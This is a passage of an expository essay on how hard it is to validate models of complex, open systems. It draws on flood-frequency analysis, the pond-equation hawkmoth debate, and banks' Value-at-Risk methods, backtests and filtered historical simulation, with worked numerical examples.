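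Nobody can deliberately make a banking system fail to test whether a model correctly predicted the point of failure. Even when people do change a complex system, the change happens once, and they can't observe the same years without it. If floods after a dam removal are smaller than the model predicted, the model may be wrong or the decade may have been dry.

Estimates of rare outcomes are hard to test even when the system does not change. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of a certain flood at 0.5 percent, but the true chance is 1 percent. The probability of 50 years without such a flood is 78 percent at the model's estimate and about 60 percent at the true chance, so a flood-free record does little to show which is right. A test with a 5 percent chance of rejecting a correct model and an 80 percent chance of detecting this error would need about 1,800 years of data. Combining records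 from many rivers reduces the number of years needed, but by less than the number of rivers suggests, because one storm can flood several of them.

A simulation can also miss a rare failure that its own rules allow. Parhizkar and Mosleh warn that a model's simplifications can easily hide the paths that lead to such failures. They add that even fairly simple systems have a nearly infinite number of possible paths, so engineers can simulate only a small share of them. A set of runs without a disaster is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe.

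Modellers therefore resort to testing the model against history, but they have usually already used most of that history to tune it. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies, a small sample, in which hydrologists compared the predictions of groundwater models with what happened years later. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, although people had called them validated. Typically, the modellers had misunderstood the system or had failed to foresee a later change in it, and several had tuned their models on periods too short to show the full range of conditions.

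Economic forecasters did something similar more openly. According to Lucas, they often re-estimated their equations and shifted them by the average of their recent errors. He thought this was sensible for forecasting the next few quarters. But because the forecasters kept correcting the equations, their success was no evidence that the equations were right.

Finally, many models can fit the same history. Both earlier models of the town's dam fit because the share of rain that runs off, multiplied by the share of the peak that the dam lets through, was 0.48 in each. Any other pair of shares with that product would fit too. The dam could therefore let through anywhere from 48 to 100 percent of the peak, so removing it could raise floods by anywhere from 0 to 108 percent.

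The hydrologist Keith Beven calls this equifinality. He argues that modellers should keep every version that fits acceptably and report the spread of predictions, instead of using only the best fit. A spread of 0 to 108 percent is no use for designing a levee, but engineers can learn from it what to measure. If field crews found that 55 to 65 percent of the rain runs off, the dam would have to be letting through 74 to 87 percent of the peak, and removing it would raise floods by about 15 to 35 percent.

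### Can anyone verify a model of an open system?

Engineers often distinguish verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks the equations themselves. Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that verification can be done with a high degree of confidence and that validation is the major bottleneck.

Oreskes and colleagues use "verify" in its ordinary sense of establishing truth, and they think models of natural systems cannot be verified. They give the example of a scientist who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the scientist is out because of a death in the family. The statement was an honest account of the scientist's plans, but it left out events that could change them. A failed prediction shows that the main claim was false only in a closed system,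 where nothing from outside can interfere. Natural systems are open, so the fault may lie in any of the other assumptions needed to get the prediction.

A successful prediction is no more conclusive than a failed one. A river model that predicts the right water level may still be wrong, because incorrect assumptions can also lead to a correct prediction. More measurements can't always show whether a model is right. Hydrologists measure the properties of rock at the scale of a borehole, but one cell of a groundwater model may be kilometres across, and drilling enough boreholes to measure the whole cell would change how the water flows.

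The argument is sound, but Oreskes and colleagues accept that it applies to every scientific hypothesis, so it can't be a reason to trust a base rate over a river model, or Newton's laws over either. They differ in how much support they have. Oreskes and colleagues say that such support comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of successful tests. Rykiel found that researchers writing about ecological models openly contradicted one another about what follows. Some called validation essential, some called it impossible, and others held that one can only show a model to be invalid.

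The philosopher Wendy Parker responds to this problem much as Rykiel does, by asking only whether a model is adequate for its purpose. A model that puts every water level a foot too high could still be adequate for estimating how much the dam lowers floods. The evidence then has to support the model's adequacy for that purpose, and each test needs an argument that links it to the purpose.

Oreskes and colleagues had already noted a problem with this standard. Analysts working on Yucca Mountain, the proposed US nuclear waste repository in Nevada, had written that a model only had to be adequate for checking compliance with federal regulations. That leaves open whether the regulations themselves are adequate and who decides whether they are. Someone has to state the model's purpose and the tolerable error before the test.

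### A small error in the equations

Even a model that is almost right may be unfit for some purposes, such as forecasting probabilities. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues this using the example of an imaginary pond. Let x be this week's fish population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, and let u = x(1 − x). A modeller believes that next week's fraction will be 4u, but the true value is 3.92u + 0.32u². The two equations' results for next week never differ by more than 0.005.

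Starting from x = 0.2, the model gives 0.82 after four weeks and the true equation gives 0.79, but after eight weeks they give 0.40 and 0.93. Both equations are chaotic, so tiny differences grow quickly. When the difference is in the starting point, forecasters call this the butterfly effect. They deal with it by running a model from many slightly different starting points and using the share of runs that end in a given range as the probability of that range.

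Frigg and colleagues did this with 1,024 starting points. The model's probabilities and the true ones overlapped well after two and four weeks, but after eight weeks they barely overlapped, and the modeller thought the actual outcomes very unlikely. The two sets of probabilities roughly agreed at eight weeks for only about a quarter of the 2,048 starting distributions tested.

Even the four-week forecasts that looked good were costly to rely on. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that used them to set its odds, and nine gamblers who knew no more than the house. Every round, each gambler bet a tenth of their money on outcomes whose stated probability fell within one band. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their original stake. In simulations of casinos with £1 million each and different starting distributions, most went bust within a few rounds and none lasted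 beyond about 40. A casino could survive the nine gamblers by setting its odds as if every outcome were at least 20 percent likely, but the adjusted figures no longer add up to one, so they are not probabilities.

Frigg and colleagues call the damage done by small errors in a model's equations the hawkmoth effect. They argue that it is probably common in nonlinear models, where effects are not proportional to causes, and that anyone who uses such a model for prediction should have to show that the model does not suffer from it. They base this on mathematical results about structural stability. A system is structurally stable if its behaviour keeps the same overall form when its equations change slightly. They acknowledge that they know of no rigorous proof that these results imply bad probability forecasts.

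Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) dispute that step in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*. A system lacks structural stability if even one of the models arbitrarily close to it behaves in a qualitatively different way. This doesn't show that most nearby models behave differently, or that the errors become large. The solar system is structurally unstable by this definition, yet astronomers predict it very well. The standard definition applies only to systems in which each state has only one possible predecessor, so it doesn't cover the pond equation, where shares of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

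They also deny that the two pond equations are close in any useful sense. They prove that one can mix a little of any function into an equation and keep the one-week error as small as one likes. Some of the resulting models will go badly wrong and others will stay accurate indefinitely, so a single bad case doesn't show what effect modellers' ordinary mistakes have. Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, likewise suggest that the pond analogy may have limited force for climate models. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail.

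The critics have the stronger argument on the general claim. The pond example shows that a nearly correct model can give disastrous probabilities, but not how often this happens. Nabergall and colleagues report that most small changes to weather and climate models make little difference, though they also cite real cases in which a model's structure mattered. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached the United States in 2012, the European weather model predicted landfall in New York very accurately, while the American model predicted that the storm would go out to sea. Nabergall and colleagues recommend examining the evidence case by case. This is sensible where evidence exists, but it doesn't help the user of an untested model.

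The pond results are more encouraging for someone who needs only the range of outcomes. After 16 and 32 weeks, the two sets of probabilities were similar again, because each equation settles into its own long-run pattern and the two patterns were alike. The model could not predict what would happen in week eight, but it described reasonably well how the pond varies over the years. Frigg and colleagues caution that other systems may not behave this way, and that a changing system such as the climate has no fixed long-run pattern to settle into.

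### Results about the model and results about the world

In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) describe the mistake of treating a model's results as facts about the real world. Model-land is their name for an imaginary world in which the simulation is perfect. If 5 percent of a model's runs end in a flood, someone who announces a 5 percent chance of a flood is assuming, often without noticing, that the model has the right structure. A Big Surprise, their term for an event that the model can't produce, always has a probability of zero in model-land.

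Climate models used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change produced a range for global temperature in 2100 that covered 90 percent of the model results. The panel's experts, many of whom had worked on the models, stated that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside that range. Their judgement raised the estimated chance of an outcome outside the range from one in ten to about one in three. Their figure may be wrong too, but a planner who took the 90 percent at face value would have prepared for too narrow a range.

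Adding detail does not reliably improve a model. Thompson and Smith point out that each added process interacts with the others and makes tuning harder, so a more realistic model can be less accurate. They also object to using a model merely because it is the best available. They worked with a network of aid agencies that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money. They found that forecasts of a heatwave in Pakistan were good enough to act on several days ahead, but for some other hazards they expected to advise the agencies to ignore the forecast and decide on other grounds.

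### When validation works

The heatwave forecasts were trustworthy because forecasters could compare many earlier ones with the weather that followed. Thompson and Smith call such tasks weather-like, and call tasks climate-like when the outcome arrives too late to help. Frequent outcomes make a model's errors easier to detect. If a model gives a 10 percent chance of rain on each of 1,000 days, it should rain on about 100 of them and, if the days are roughly independent, on between 81 and 119 with 95 percent probability. If the true rate were 15 percent, forecasters would be able to detect the error within three years.

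Repeated scoring also exposes errors in a model's structure, which weather forecasters have then corrected. Nabergall and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in weather forecasts to better representation of physical processes. Whitaker and colleagues report that in the days before Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in 2005, forecasters aided by simulations predicted its strength and position with remarkable accuracy. Although Katrina was an extreme storm, the forecasters were predicting the next few days of an existing storm, a task they had practised on many others. Their success doesn't show that anyone could estimate how often such storms will form in 2080.

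When a whole system has produced too few outcomes to test a model against, engineers can test its parts. They can run a pump or a valve thousands of times and combine the failure rates in a fault tree, as they do for reactors. This validates the parts, but the assembled system can still fail in a way the models missed, as the C-17 did. Whitaker and colleagues see a critical need to move from analysing components to analysing large systems of interacting components.

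Well-established physical laws also help with the problem Lucas raised, because an intervention doesn't alter them. After the owner removes a dam, water will still run downhill, and the volume that enters a stretch of river will still equal the volume that leaves it plus whatever stays behind. These laws have also passed tests in a wide variety of conditions. But a model that uses them can still leave something out. Nabergall and colleagues note that atmospheric models without the chemical reactions on polar stratospheric clouds could never have produced the ozone hole, however many starting points anyone tried.

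Some parts of a model of the river town would be much easier to test than others. The engineers could test the channel calculations within days, at least for flows the town can safely take, by having the operator release a known volume of water and measuring how high it rises at each bridge. They have no comparable way to find out how many houses people will build behind a new levee.

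## Why practitioners rely on observed history

People who estimate risk for a living must do so before a causal model has passed every test. Most large banks whose methods are public estimate market losses from past prices, and US flood engineers estimate floods from past peaks.

Banks are the better-documented case because they publish their methods. In *The level and quality of Value-at-Risk disclosure by commercial banks*, Perignon and Smith (2010) examined what a sample of US and international banks disclosed about their VaR between 1996 and 2005. Historical simulation was by far the most popular method. The banks disclosed more over time, but the quality of the figures showed no sign of improvement.

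In the most recent count, 67 percent of the 43 EU banks that supervisors allow to use their own market-risk models used historical simulation, according to the European Banking Authority's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026). The share in 2020 was 72 percent of 54 banks, according to the Risk.net article *Most EU banks use historical simulation approach to VAR*.

The main alternatives aren't causal models either. In a bank's Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws thousands of random price changes from a statistical model fitted to past prices. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, followed 17 of the largest US, Canadian and European banks. Fewer than half used Monte Carlo after the 2008 financial crisis, and fewer than a third did by 2020. Monte Carlo uses the historical record differently from methods that apply past price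 changes directly, but both describe how prices have moved without representing why.

### How historical simulation works

Suppose a bank holds $80 million of shares and $50 million of government bonds. Its risk manager collects the price changes of the last 250 trading days. On the first of those days, share prices fell by 2 percent and bond prices rose by 0.6 percent. The same changes today would cost the bank $1.6 million on its shares and earn it $0.3 million on its bonds, a net loss of $1.3 million. The manager repeats this for the other 249 days, always using today's holdings, and ranks the results. One percent of 250 is 2.5, so the estimated 99% VaR lies between the second- and third-largest losses. If those are $2.3 million and $2.1 million, the VaR is about $2.2 million.

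EU rules require banks to estimate the loss over ten days. Most banks multiply the one-day figure by the square root of 10, which gives about $7 million here. This shortcut assumes that price changes on different days are independent and that markets are equally volatile throughout. Supervisors multiply the result by at least three to set the bank's capital requirement.

The risk manager has already chosen how much price history to use and how to weight it. In the EBA count, 57 percent of banks used one year of prices, the legal minimum, and very few used more than two. About 77 percent weighted every day equally, so a price change from eleven months ago counted as much as yesterday's.

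After a calm year, this method gives a low VaR. Regulators therefore also require a stressed VaR, which is the same calculation with prices from an earlier year of severe market stress. Of the 43 banks, 22 used a year from the 2008–2009 crisis. The stressed figures averaged a little over twice the ordinary ones.

### The reasons risk managers give

Finger listed the reasons risk managers usually gave him for choosing historical simulation. They said it was easy to explain, conservative and "assumption-free", captured heavy tails, and showed them what could go wrong. Some added that their regulator liked it. He noticed that nobody said it produced good forecasts. His list comes from conversations rather than a survey, and he had a stake in the question because his firm, RiskMetrics, had built its own models on volatility forecasts.

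Historical simulation is simple to state, but a risk manager still has to decide how to measure past price changes. Suppose an interest rate once rose from 4 to 4.4 percent in a day, an increase of 0.4 percentage points, or one tenth. If the rate is now 1 percent, adding 0.4 percentage points would take it to 1.4 percent, while raising it by one tenth would take it to 1.1 percent. The loss on a bond would be roughly four times as large in the first case. The European Banking Authority (EBA) names this choice as one reason why banks report different values at risk (VaRs) for identical portfolios. In its 2025 exercise, a bank at the upper quartile typically reported a VaR about a third higher than a bank at the lower quartile. The differences shrank but did not disappear when the EBA compared only banks that used historical simulation.

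Whether the method is conservative depends on the year it draws on. Finger said that the risk manager effectively assumes that the worst day of the past year is the worst that could happen. He also doubted that anyone should want a conservative estimate for its own sake. JPMorgan Chase, which used historical simulation, had disclosed only three losses larger than its 99% VaR in four years, when an accurate estimate would have led to about ten. Société Générale had disclosed none in three years. Finger thought this should worry shareholders, because if the banks managed themselves by these figures, they were holding too much capital or taking too little risk. He hoped that they were ignoring the figures, in which case the disclosure was merely useless.

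The "assumption-free" label troubled Finger because people forget to question assumptions that nobody has to write down.

The claim about fat tails is correct, since the sample includes any extreme days in the year. Finger replied that this matters less than people think. At the 99% level, replacing a normal distribution with a realistic heavy-tailed one of the same volatility raises the VaR by 12 percent. Ignoring changes in volatility can cause an error of up to 50 percent, and using a sample of only 250 days can cause one of up to 35 percent. But his comparison holds only at the 99% level. For the loss exceeded on one day in 1,000, the same heavy-tailed distribution gives a figure 48 percent higher than the normal one. A year of prices is unlikely to contain such a day, so historical simulation is least informative about the extreme losses for which the shape of the tail matters most.

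Finger proposed adjusting for volatility first. The risk manager divides each past price change by the volatility that a good model would have forecast for that day, then multiplies the result by today's forecast volatility. If forecast volatility was 1 percent on the day of a 2 percent fall and is 3 percent today, the fall becomes 6 percent. The extreme days stay in the sample, but their size now depends on today's forecast volatility. Researchers call this filtered historical simulation.

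Finger's favorite reason was that each scenario has a date. A bank's managers learn little from hearing that their critical loss occurs in scenario 347 of a Monte Carlo simulation, but if it occurs in a repeat of September 19, they can remember that day and ask how worried they should be about another like it. Although the calculation doesn't include causes, they can also recall what caused the price changes and consider whether it could happen again.

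Historical simulation covers only days that have happened, and the combination of price changes that would hurt today's portfolio most may never have occurred on a single day. Finger suggested labelling each of the worst Monte Carlo scenarios with the historical episode it most resembles, such as the 1997 Asian crisis. He favored keeping historical simulation alongside statistical forecasts, as banks use stress tests, so that it could provide insight without having to forecast accurately.

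### Planning from the record or from imagined scenarios

Risk managers who distrust the historical record can write scenarios for events that have never happened. Tony Hughes, who builds credit-risk models, argued against relying on such scenarios after the Covid-19 pandemic. Hughes (2023) admits in *A Defense of Empirical Risk Management* that the models had underestimated mortgage losses in the subprime crisis, and that in 2020 they predicted catastrophic losses that never came. Unemployment soared, as in earlier recessions, but credit losses barely rose. This resembles the failure Lucas described, because governments were supporting households and firms in ways the record did not reflect.

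Hughes still preferred models based on the historical record, because bankers can compare the models' estimates with outcomes and correct them. Nobody can effectively validate a scenario for a very unlikely event, so a bank has no way to tell good speculation from bad. He doubted that scenarios would have helped in 2019 even if a bank had imagined a pandemic. The bank could have learned something about how people and governments respond by studying the 1918 influenza, SARS and MERS, but it would still have been unlikely to predict low credit losses. Even if it had, nobody would have taken the forecast seriously while unemployment was soaring.

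Hughes also argued that a bank that changes its strategy to prepare for a threat usually loses by it. The threat may never arrive, it may do no harm, or the new strategy may fail to prevent the harm. The bank gains only if the threat is harmful and the strategy works. This argument is weak because he counts the outcomes without weighing them, and by the same reasoning nobody should buy fire insurance. If preparing costs $1 million and would save $50 million when it works, it pays whenever the chance of that saving is above 2 percent. But it is hard to know whether the chance is 1 percent or 4 percent, so the argument again depends on validation, where his case is stronger.

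deRitis (2025), in *Inconceivable*, makes the opposite case. He is deputy chief economist at Moody's Analytics, where his work includes designing scenarios. He argues that the worst events have no meaningful precedent, so risk managers should ask what could break the assumptions that their institution depends on. In his example, a cyberattack disables a bank's internet provider. The bank might cope with that alone, but the outage also affects its trading partners and its suppliers of market data. Staff process payments by hand, traders lose their risk tools just as prices become volatile, press reports frighten depositors, and a run begins.

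A chain like this is an informal causal model, and deRitis attaches no probability to it. He says that anyone who can easily explain why a scenario won't happen isn't thinking hard enough about how it could. This advice may stop people from dismissing a threat too soon, but it gives a bank no way to reject an implausible scenario, and a bank can't prepare for everything. He also acknowledges that success is hard to measure, because preparation that works may leave nothing to observe.

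Even so, a bank can check some links in the chain without knowing how likely the whole chain is. deRitis warns that a backup communication system may depend on the same supplier as the main one, and an engineer can check whether it does. Similarly, Hughes says the most useful thing banks had done before Covid was to practise working from home, which would also have helped in a transport strike or a nuclear accident.

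Later that year, Hughes (2023) conceded in *Risk Management and Radical Uncertainty* that people should expect models to fail where history gives no clues. He accepted informal scenarios that help managers think about the direction of an effect, but he objected to people who called an event unpredictable and then published precise forecasts of its effect on a loan portfolio. He and deRitis still disagree about how much time to spend on imagined disasters. Both argue from experience, and neither counts how often banks gained from either approach to planning.

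### Why flood engineers standardised on the record

US flood engineers have less freedom than banks to choose their method. In Bulletin 17C, the current federal guidelines, England and colleagues ask federal agencies to use one procedure in all their planning for water and related land, and encourage states, local governments and private firms to do the same. They justify this uniformity by the number of bodies that share the work. If one agency designed a levee with its own method and another mapped the floodplain with a different one, the two could disagree about which houses the levee protects.

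The procedure requires at least ten years of annual peaks, and under the guidelines, analysts use it for floods with a yearly chance between 10 percent and about 0.2 percent. The river town's 1-in-200-year flood falls within that range. The analyst fits the log-Pearson Type III curve and calculates a confidence interval, but first tests for very small peaks that could distort the large-flood end of the curve. At Orestimba Creek in California, where 12 of 82 years had no flow at all, analysts using this test set aside every peak below 782 cubic feet per second. Engineers can use dry years to estimate how often the creek floods, but can learn little from them about how large the floods can be.

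Under the guidelines, analysts who want to learn more about rare floods first try to extend the record. They consult newspapers and old high-water marks, and geologists look for scarred trees and for sediment left by ancient floods. For each year before the gauge existed, the analyst estimates the smallest flood that would have left evidence. If there is no evidence for a year, the analyst records that any flood that year was below that size, which is much more informative than leaving the year blank.

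Historical and geological evidence can change an estimate a great deal. In June 1965, Plum Creek in Colorado reached 154,000 cubic feet per second, about 35 times the next-largest peak at the gauge. Based on the gauge record alone, this was the largest flood in a few decades, but historical and geological evidence suggests that it was the largest in more than 900 years. Along the North Platte River in Wyoming, undisturbed river terraces show that no flood has exceeded 45,000 cubic feet per second in 7,000 years. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the yearly chance of such a flood is about 0.04 percent. But that calculation assumes stationarity over all 7,000 years, which is a much stronger assumption than a shorter record requires.

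England and colleagues accept models that convert rainfall into river flow as a useful addition. They want analysts to calibrate these models to extreme floods and report the uncertainty, because the flood estimates can be too low or too high. The log-Pearson curve did well in tests such as those at the University of Texas before the 1976 edition, but these tests only compared ways of fitting the record, so they are not evidence that fitting the record is better than modelling the river.

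Standards also stay in use after the reasons for them are gone. *Log-Pearson Type III Distribution Fitting Procedure*, in the Texas Department of Transportation's design manual, calls the method the standard of practice, though it lets designers depart from it when the curve doesn't seem to fit. Its detailed steps still came from the previous edition of the federal guidance after the new one was published.

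### Accuracy, cost and accountability

Few of these reasons are evidence that the record gives accurate estimates. The best evidence of that kind for banks comes from *The Historical Simulation Method for Value-at-Risk* (2012), a review of 38 papers. Historical simulation did better than many other methods when researchers only counted exceedances, the days when losses exceeded the VaR. It lost this advantage when they also tested whether exceedances clustered. A bank with ten exceedances in 1,000 days has the right number for a 99% VaR, even if all ten came in the same month. More sophisticated models of volatility were not much better at avoiding clusters, and filtered historical simulation did best.

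This fits Perignon and Smith's finding that VaRs from historical simulation contained very little information about how volatile a bank's trading revenue would be. The method can get the long-run frequency of bad days about right and still give little warning of when they will come. None of these studies compared it with a causal model of markets, so we can't infer from its popularity which would be more accurate.

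Cost and lack of data explain more of this reliance on observed history. A large bank's portfolio can depend on several thousand prices. A typical Monte Carlo model needs some estimate of how the prices in each pair move together, and 1,000 prices form 499,500 pairs. With historical simulation, the bank can skip this step because each past day already contains the changes that occurred together. Similarly, the river town's engineers can fit a flood curve to 50 peaks, but a river model needs much more data. These are good reasons to start with the record, but 250 days or 50 peaks still provide little information about the tail.

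The remaining reasons concern the people the estimator must answer to. Bank supervisors count exceedances and raise the capital multiplier when there are too many. The 2012 review suggests that this helps explain why banks like historical simulation, since it does well on that measure. Banks may also like it because it saves capital. Mariathasan and colleagues estimate that using Monte Carlo raises a bank's reported VaR by about 10 percent, and that using more than a year of data goes with a VaR about 50 percent higher. Banks with little equity were roughly 30 percent less likely to make the more conservative choices. The banks seldom changed their simulation method or the length of their data, so these results come largely from comparing different banks, which may have differed in other ways. Still, a bank's choice of method is poor evidence of what its experts believe about accuracy if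 the choice also affects how much capital it must hold.

Regulators can also dictate the method. The EBA reports that most EU banks that now calculate market-risk capital with their own models are likely to switch to a standard formula. For decades, California required home insurers to base the catastrophe part of their rates on past losses.

An engineer may have to justify a levee to a client or, after a flood, to a court. If the engineer followed the federal guidelines, another engineer can repeat the calculation from the same peak flows and should get nearly the same answer. An engineer who built a river model would have to defend every choice in it, so the standard method carries less professional risk, whether or not it protects the town better.

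The guidelines put the burden of proof on analysts who depart from the standard method, requiring them to support the departure with a study and show what the standard method would have given. England and colleagues assumed stationarity when they developed the procedure and did not evaluate any method of allowing for a changing climate. They tell analysts to allow for climate change where there is enough scientific evidence to quantify its effect, but to document and justify their method thoroughly. An engineer who assumes that the town's floods will stay the same has to check the peaks for trends, but does not have to provide a comparable justification.

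## Bank risk estimates checked against actual losses

Banks offer a much better test of estimates based on historical records than rivers do. A bank calculates a new VaR every trading day and learns the next day whether its loss exceeded that figure, while the river town might wait centuries to check its estimate of the 1-in-200-year flood. Risk managers call this kind of check a backtest. Nearly all the alternatives to banks' methods that researchers have backtested are also statistical, so the results show how well banks use the historical record but provide little evidence about causal models of markets.

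### Counting exceedances

A bank should have 2.5 exceedances of its 99% VaR in 250 trading days, on average. Suppose it has seven. If the VaR were accurate and the days independent, seven or more would occur in only 1.4 percent of years. Kupiec's test, the standard one, compares the likelihood of the observed days at the intended rate of 1 percent with their likelihood at the actual rate of 7/250, or 2.8 percent:

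−2 ln[(0.99^243 × 0.01^7) / (0.972^243 × 0.028^7)] = 5.5.

An accurate VaR would give a value above 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time, so the bank's VaR was probably too low.

Risk managers also want to know whether the exceedances clustered. Suppose three of the seven came the day after another exceedance. An exceedance then followed 3 of the 7 exceedance days (43 percent) but only 4 of the 242 other days (1.7 percent). Christoffersen's test compares these two rates in the same way and gives 13.5, well above the same threshold of 3.84. Because this test detects only clusters on consecutive days, researchers often add a test of the number of days between exceedances.

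US supervisors set a bank's capital multiplier solely from the number of days on which its losses exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) estimate. The multiplier is 3 for up to four exceedances in 250 days, 3.4 for five, 3.65 for seven and 4 for ten or more (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*). One year's count is weak evidence of whether a bank's VaR is accurate. A bank with an accurate VaR would have five or more exceedances in 11 percent of years. A bank whose losses exceeded its VaR twice as often as they should would still have four or fewer in 44 percent of years.

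### Five banks before and during the financial crisis

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) compared the daily 99% VaRs of five large US banks with the banks' daily trading revenue from the early 2000s into the financial crisis. Three of the banks used standard historical simulation, one used a version that responded more to recent volatility, and one simulated price changes from a fitted distribution.

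Over the whole period, four of the five banks had exceedance rates that did not differ significantly from 1 percent. But almost all the exceedances came after the start of June 2007, when the market for mortgage securities began to collapse. The banks had far too few before then and far too many afterwards, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

O'Brien and Szerszen also calculated the VaRs that simpler methods would have given, using only the previous two years of each bank's trading revenue. One was historical simulation. Another was GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), a statistical model in which volatility changes from day to day. In its simplest form,

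tomorrow's variance = a + b × today's variance + c × (today's surprise)²,

where the surprise is the difference between the day's result and its expected value, and a, b and c are numbers estimated from the record. Suppose a is 0.05, b is 0.85 and c is 0.1, and volatility is at its long-run average of 1 percent a day. After a surprise of 4 percent in either direction, tomorrow's variance is 0.05 + 0.85 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.5, so volatility rises to 1.6 percent. With normally distributed surprises, the 99% VaR rises from 2.3 to 3.7 percent of the portfolio overnight. About half of the increase in variance should then fade within 14 trading days.

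The table gives the percentage of days on which losses exceeded each VaR. An accurate VaR would give about 1 percent.

| VaR and period | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 | Bank 4 | Bank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's own, before June 2007 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | – |
| Historical simulation, before June 2007 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | – |
| GARCH, before June 2007 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | – |
| Bank's own, crisis | 4.0 | 10.0 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
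| Historical simulation, crisis | 3.8 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| GARCH, crisis | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

The fifth bank's records began too late for a comparison before the crisis. The banks' early VaRs looked cautious partly because they covered only losses on the banks' holdings, while reported revenue also included fees and interest, which made large losses rarer. New Basel rules removed this income from the comparison in 2013.

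In the crisis, the banks' VaRs rose too slowly. On average, the banks used about three years of prices and updated them with a delay of about a month. Most of the variation in the size of their daily gains and losses came from swings lasting less than three months, but such swings accounted for only 10 to 22 percent of the variation in their VaRs. Bank 2's worst loss exceeded that day's VaR by 38 times the bank's average VaR for the crisis. There was strong evidence that exceedances clustered within the crisis at banks 1, 4 and 5, weak evidence at bank 3, and none at bank 2, where exceedances were common throughout. The GARCH exceedances clustered significantly only at bank 4, but were still two to three times too frequent.

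The banks did better when O'Brien and Szerszen measured the correlation between VaR and the size of the next day's gain or loss. Before the crisis, this correlation was 0.41 for bank 3's own VaR and 0.21 for the GARCH estimate. At bank 5 during the crisis, the figures were 0.39 and 0.30. The banks' VaRs had the higher correlation in most comparisons, though GARCH did better at bank 1 in the crisis and neither VaR was very useful at banks 2 and 4. A bank knows its current holdings, whereas a model fitted to past revenue reflects earlier ones. GARCH also forecast too much volatility after very large one-day losses. Even the banks' best correlations were modest, but they are a reason not to replace the banks' models with a formula fitted to total revenue. Such a formula also can't show traders which holdings create the risk.

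O'Brien and Szerszen recount similar earlier results from *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2002), which studied six large US banks from 1998 to 2000. Those banks' VaRs were also too high overall, yet the losses that exceeded them clustered in the turmoil after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, a pattern that returned on a larger scale in 2007. In that study, a simple GARCH model fitted to each bank's revenue was at least as accurate as the bank's own model.

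### Why large gains don't raise the estimate

Pritsker (2001), in *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, uses the stock market crash of 19 October 1987 to explain the slow response. He set the 99% VaR at the third-worst daily loss in 250 days of returns. For an investor who held the S&P 500, the crash became the worst day, so the VaR moved from the old third-worst loss to the old second-worst. Those two losses were similar, so the VaR hardly changed.

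Some risk managers try to solve this by weighting recent days more heavily. If each day counts for 1 percent less than the day after it, the latest day has a weight of just over 1 percent, so a record loss that day immediately becomes the 99% VaR. With this method, the first investor's VaR jumped to the size of the crash. Both investors faced the same turbulent market after the crash, but the short seller's VaR did not rise at first because the crash was a huge gain. It rose only after the market partly recovered over the next two days and the short seller lost money.

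Pritsker proved that with either method, the VaR estimate can rise only after a loss at least as large as the current estimate. If the estimate is accurate, such a loss occurs on 1 percent of days. In the GARCH model above, risk rises from its average level after any unexpected gain or loss larger than one standard deviation, which happens on about 32 percent of days. Historical simulation therefore misses an increase on about 31 days in 100. Most of these increases are small, but they can add up. Pritsker simulated 200 years of daily exchange rates, for which he knew the true VaR, and examined a two-year stretch for the British pound. For about ten weeks of that stretch, the true VaR was 40 to 100 percent higher than the estimate from historical simulation.

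Standard backtests barely detected these errors, so a bank could have passed its backtests for years with a VaR estimate that was often badly wrong. Losses exceeded the VaR (an exceedance) on 1.5 percent of the simulated days, close to the intended 1 percent. The errors were persistent, with a correlation of about 0.5 between errors 50 days apart, but the correlation between exceedances on nearby days was only 0.02 to 0.03. For one of the weighted versions it was about 0.015, and a test would have needed 37 years of daily data to detect it. O'Brien and Szerszen found clusters of exceedances because the crisis was so severe.

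### Filtered historical simulation

Filtered historical simulation, the adjustment Finger recommended, rescales each past price change from that day's volatility to today's. The volatility estimates can come from GARCH or a weighted average of earlier squared changes.

To estimate a ten-day VaR, a computer picks a past date at random, rescales all the price changes from that date and updates the volatilities. It repeats these steps until it has a ten-day path, and it builds thousands of such paths. Taking all the changes from the same date preserves some of the tendency of prices to move together.

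The volatility forecast depends on the size of a surprise, not on who gained from it, so the risk estimates for both investors in 1987 would have risen after the crash. In O'Brien and Szerszen's crisis data, the method had exceedance rates of 1.9 to 4.9 percent and no significant clustering at any bank. Its average rate was about the same as the GARCH model's with normal surprises and well below the average for the banks' own VaRs.

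Gurrola-Perez and Murphy (2015), in *Filtered historical simulation Value-at-Risk models and their competitors*, tested how well the adjustment works when volatility or correlation changes. They simulated 1,000 days of prices for a portfolio that gained or lost on the difference between two oil prices. An accurate 99% VaR would have had about ten exceedances. When they raised volatility by half for 200 days, historical simulation had 13 exceedances on average and four filtered versions had 8 to 11. When they halved the correlation between the two prices midway through, historical simulation had about 18 and the filtered versions had 15 to 16. The filtered versions rescaled each price separately, so they kept the old correlation between them. A bank that offsets one holding with another depends on that correlation. Pritsker found that the correlations between exchange rates changed even between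 adjacent years.

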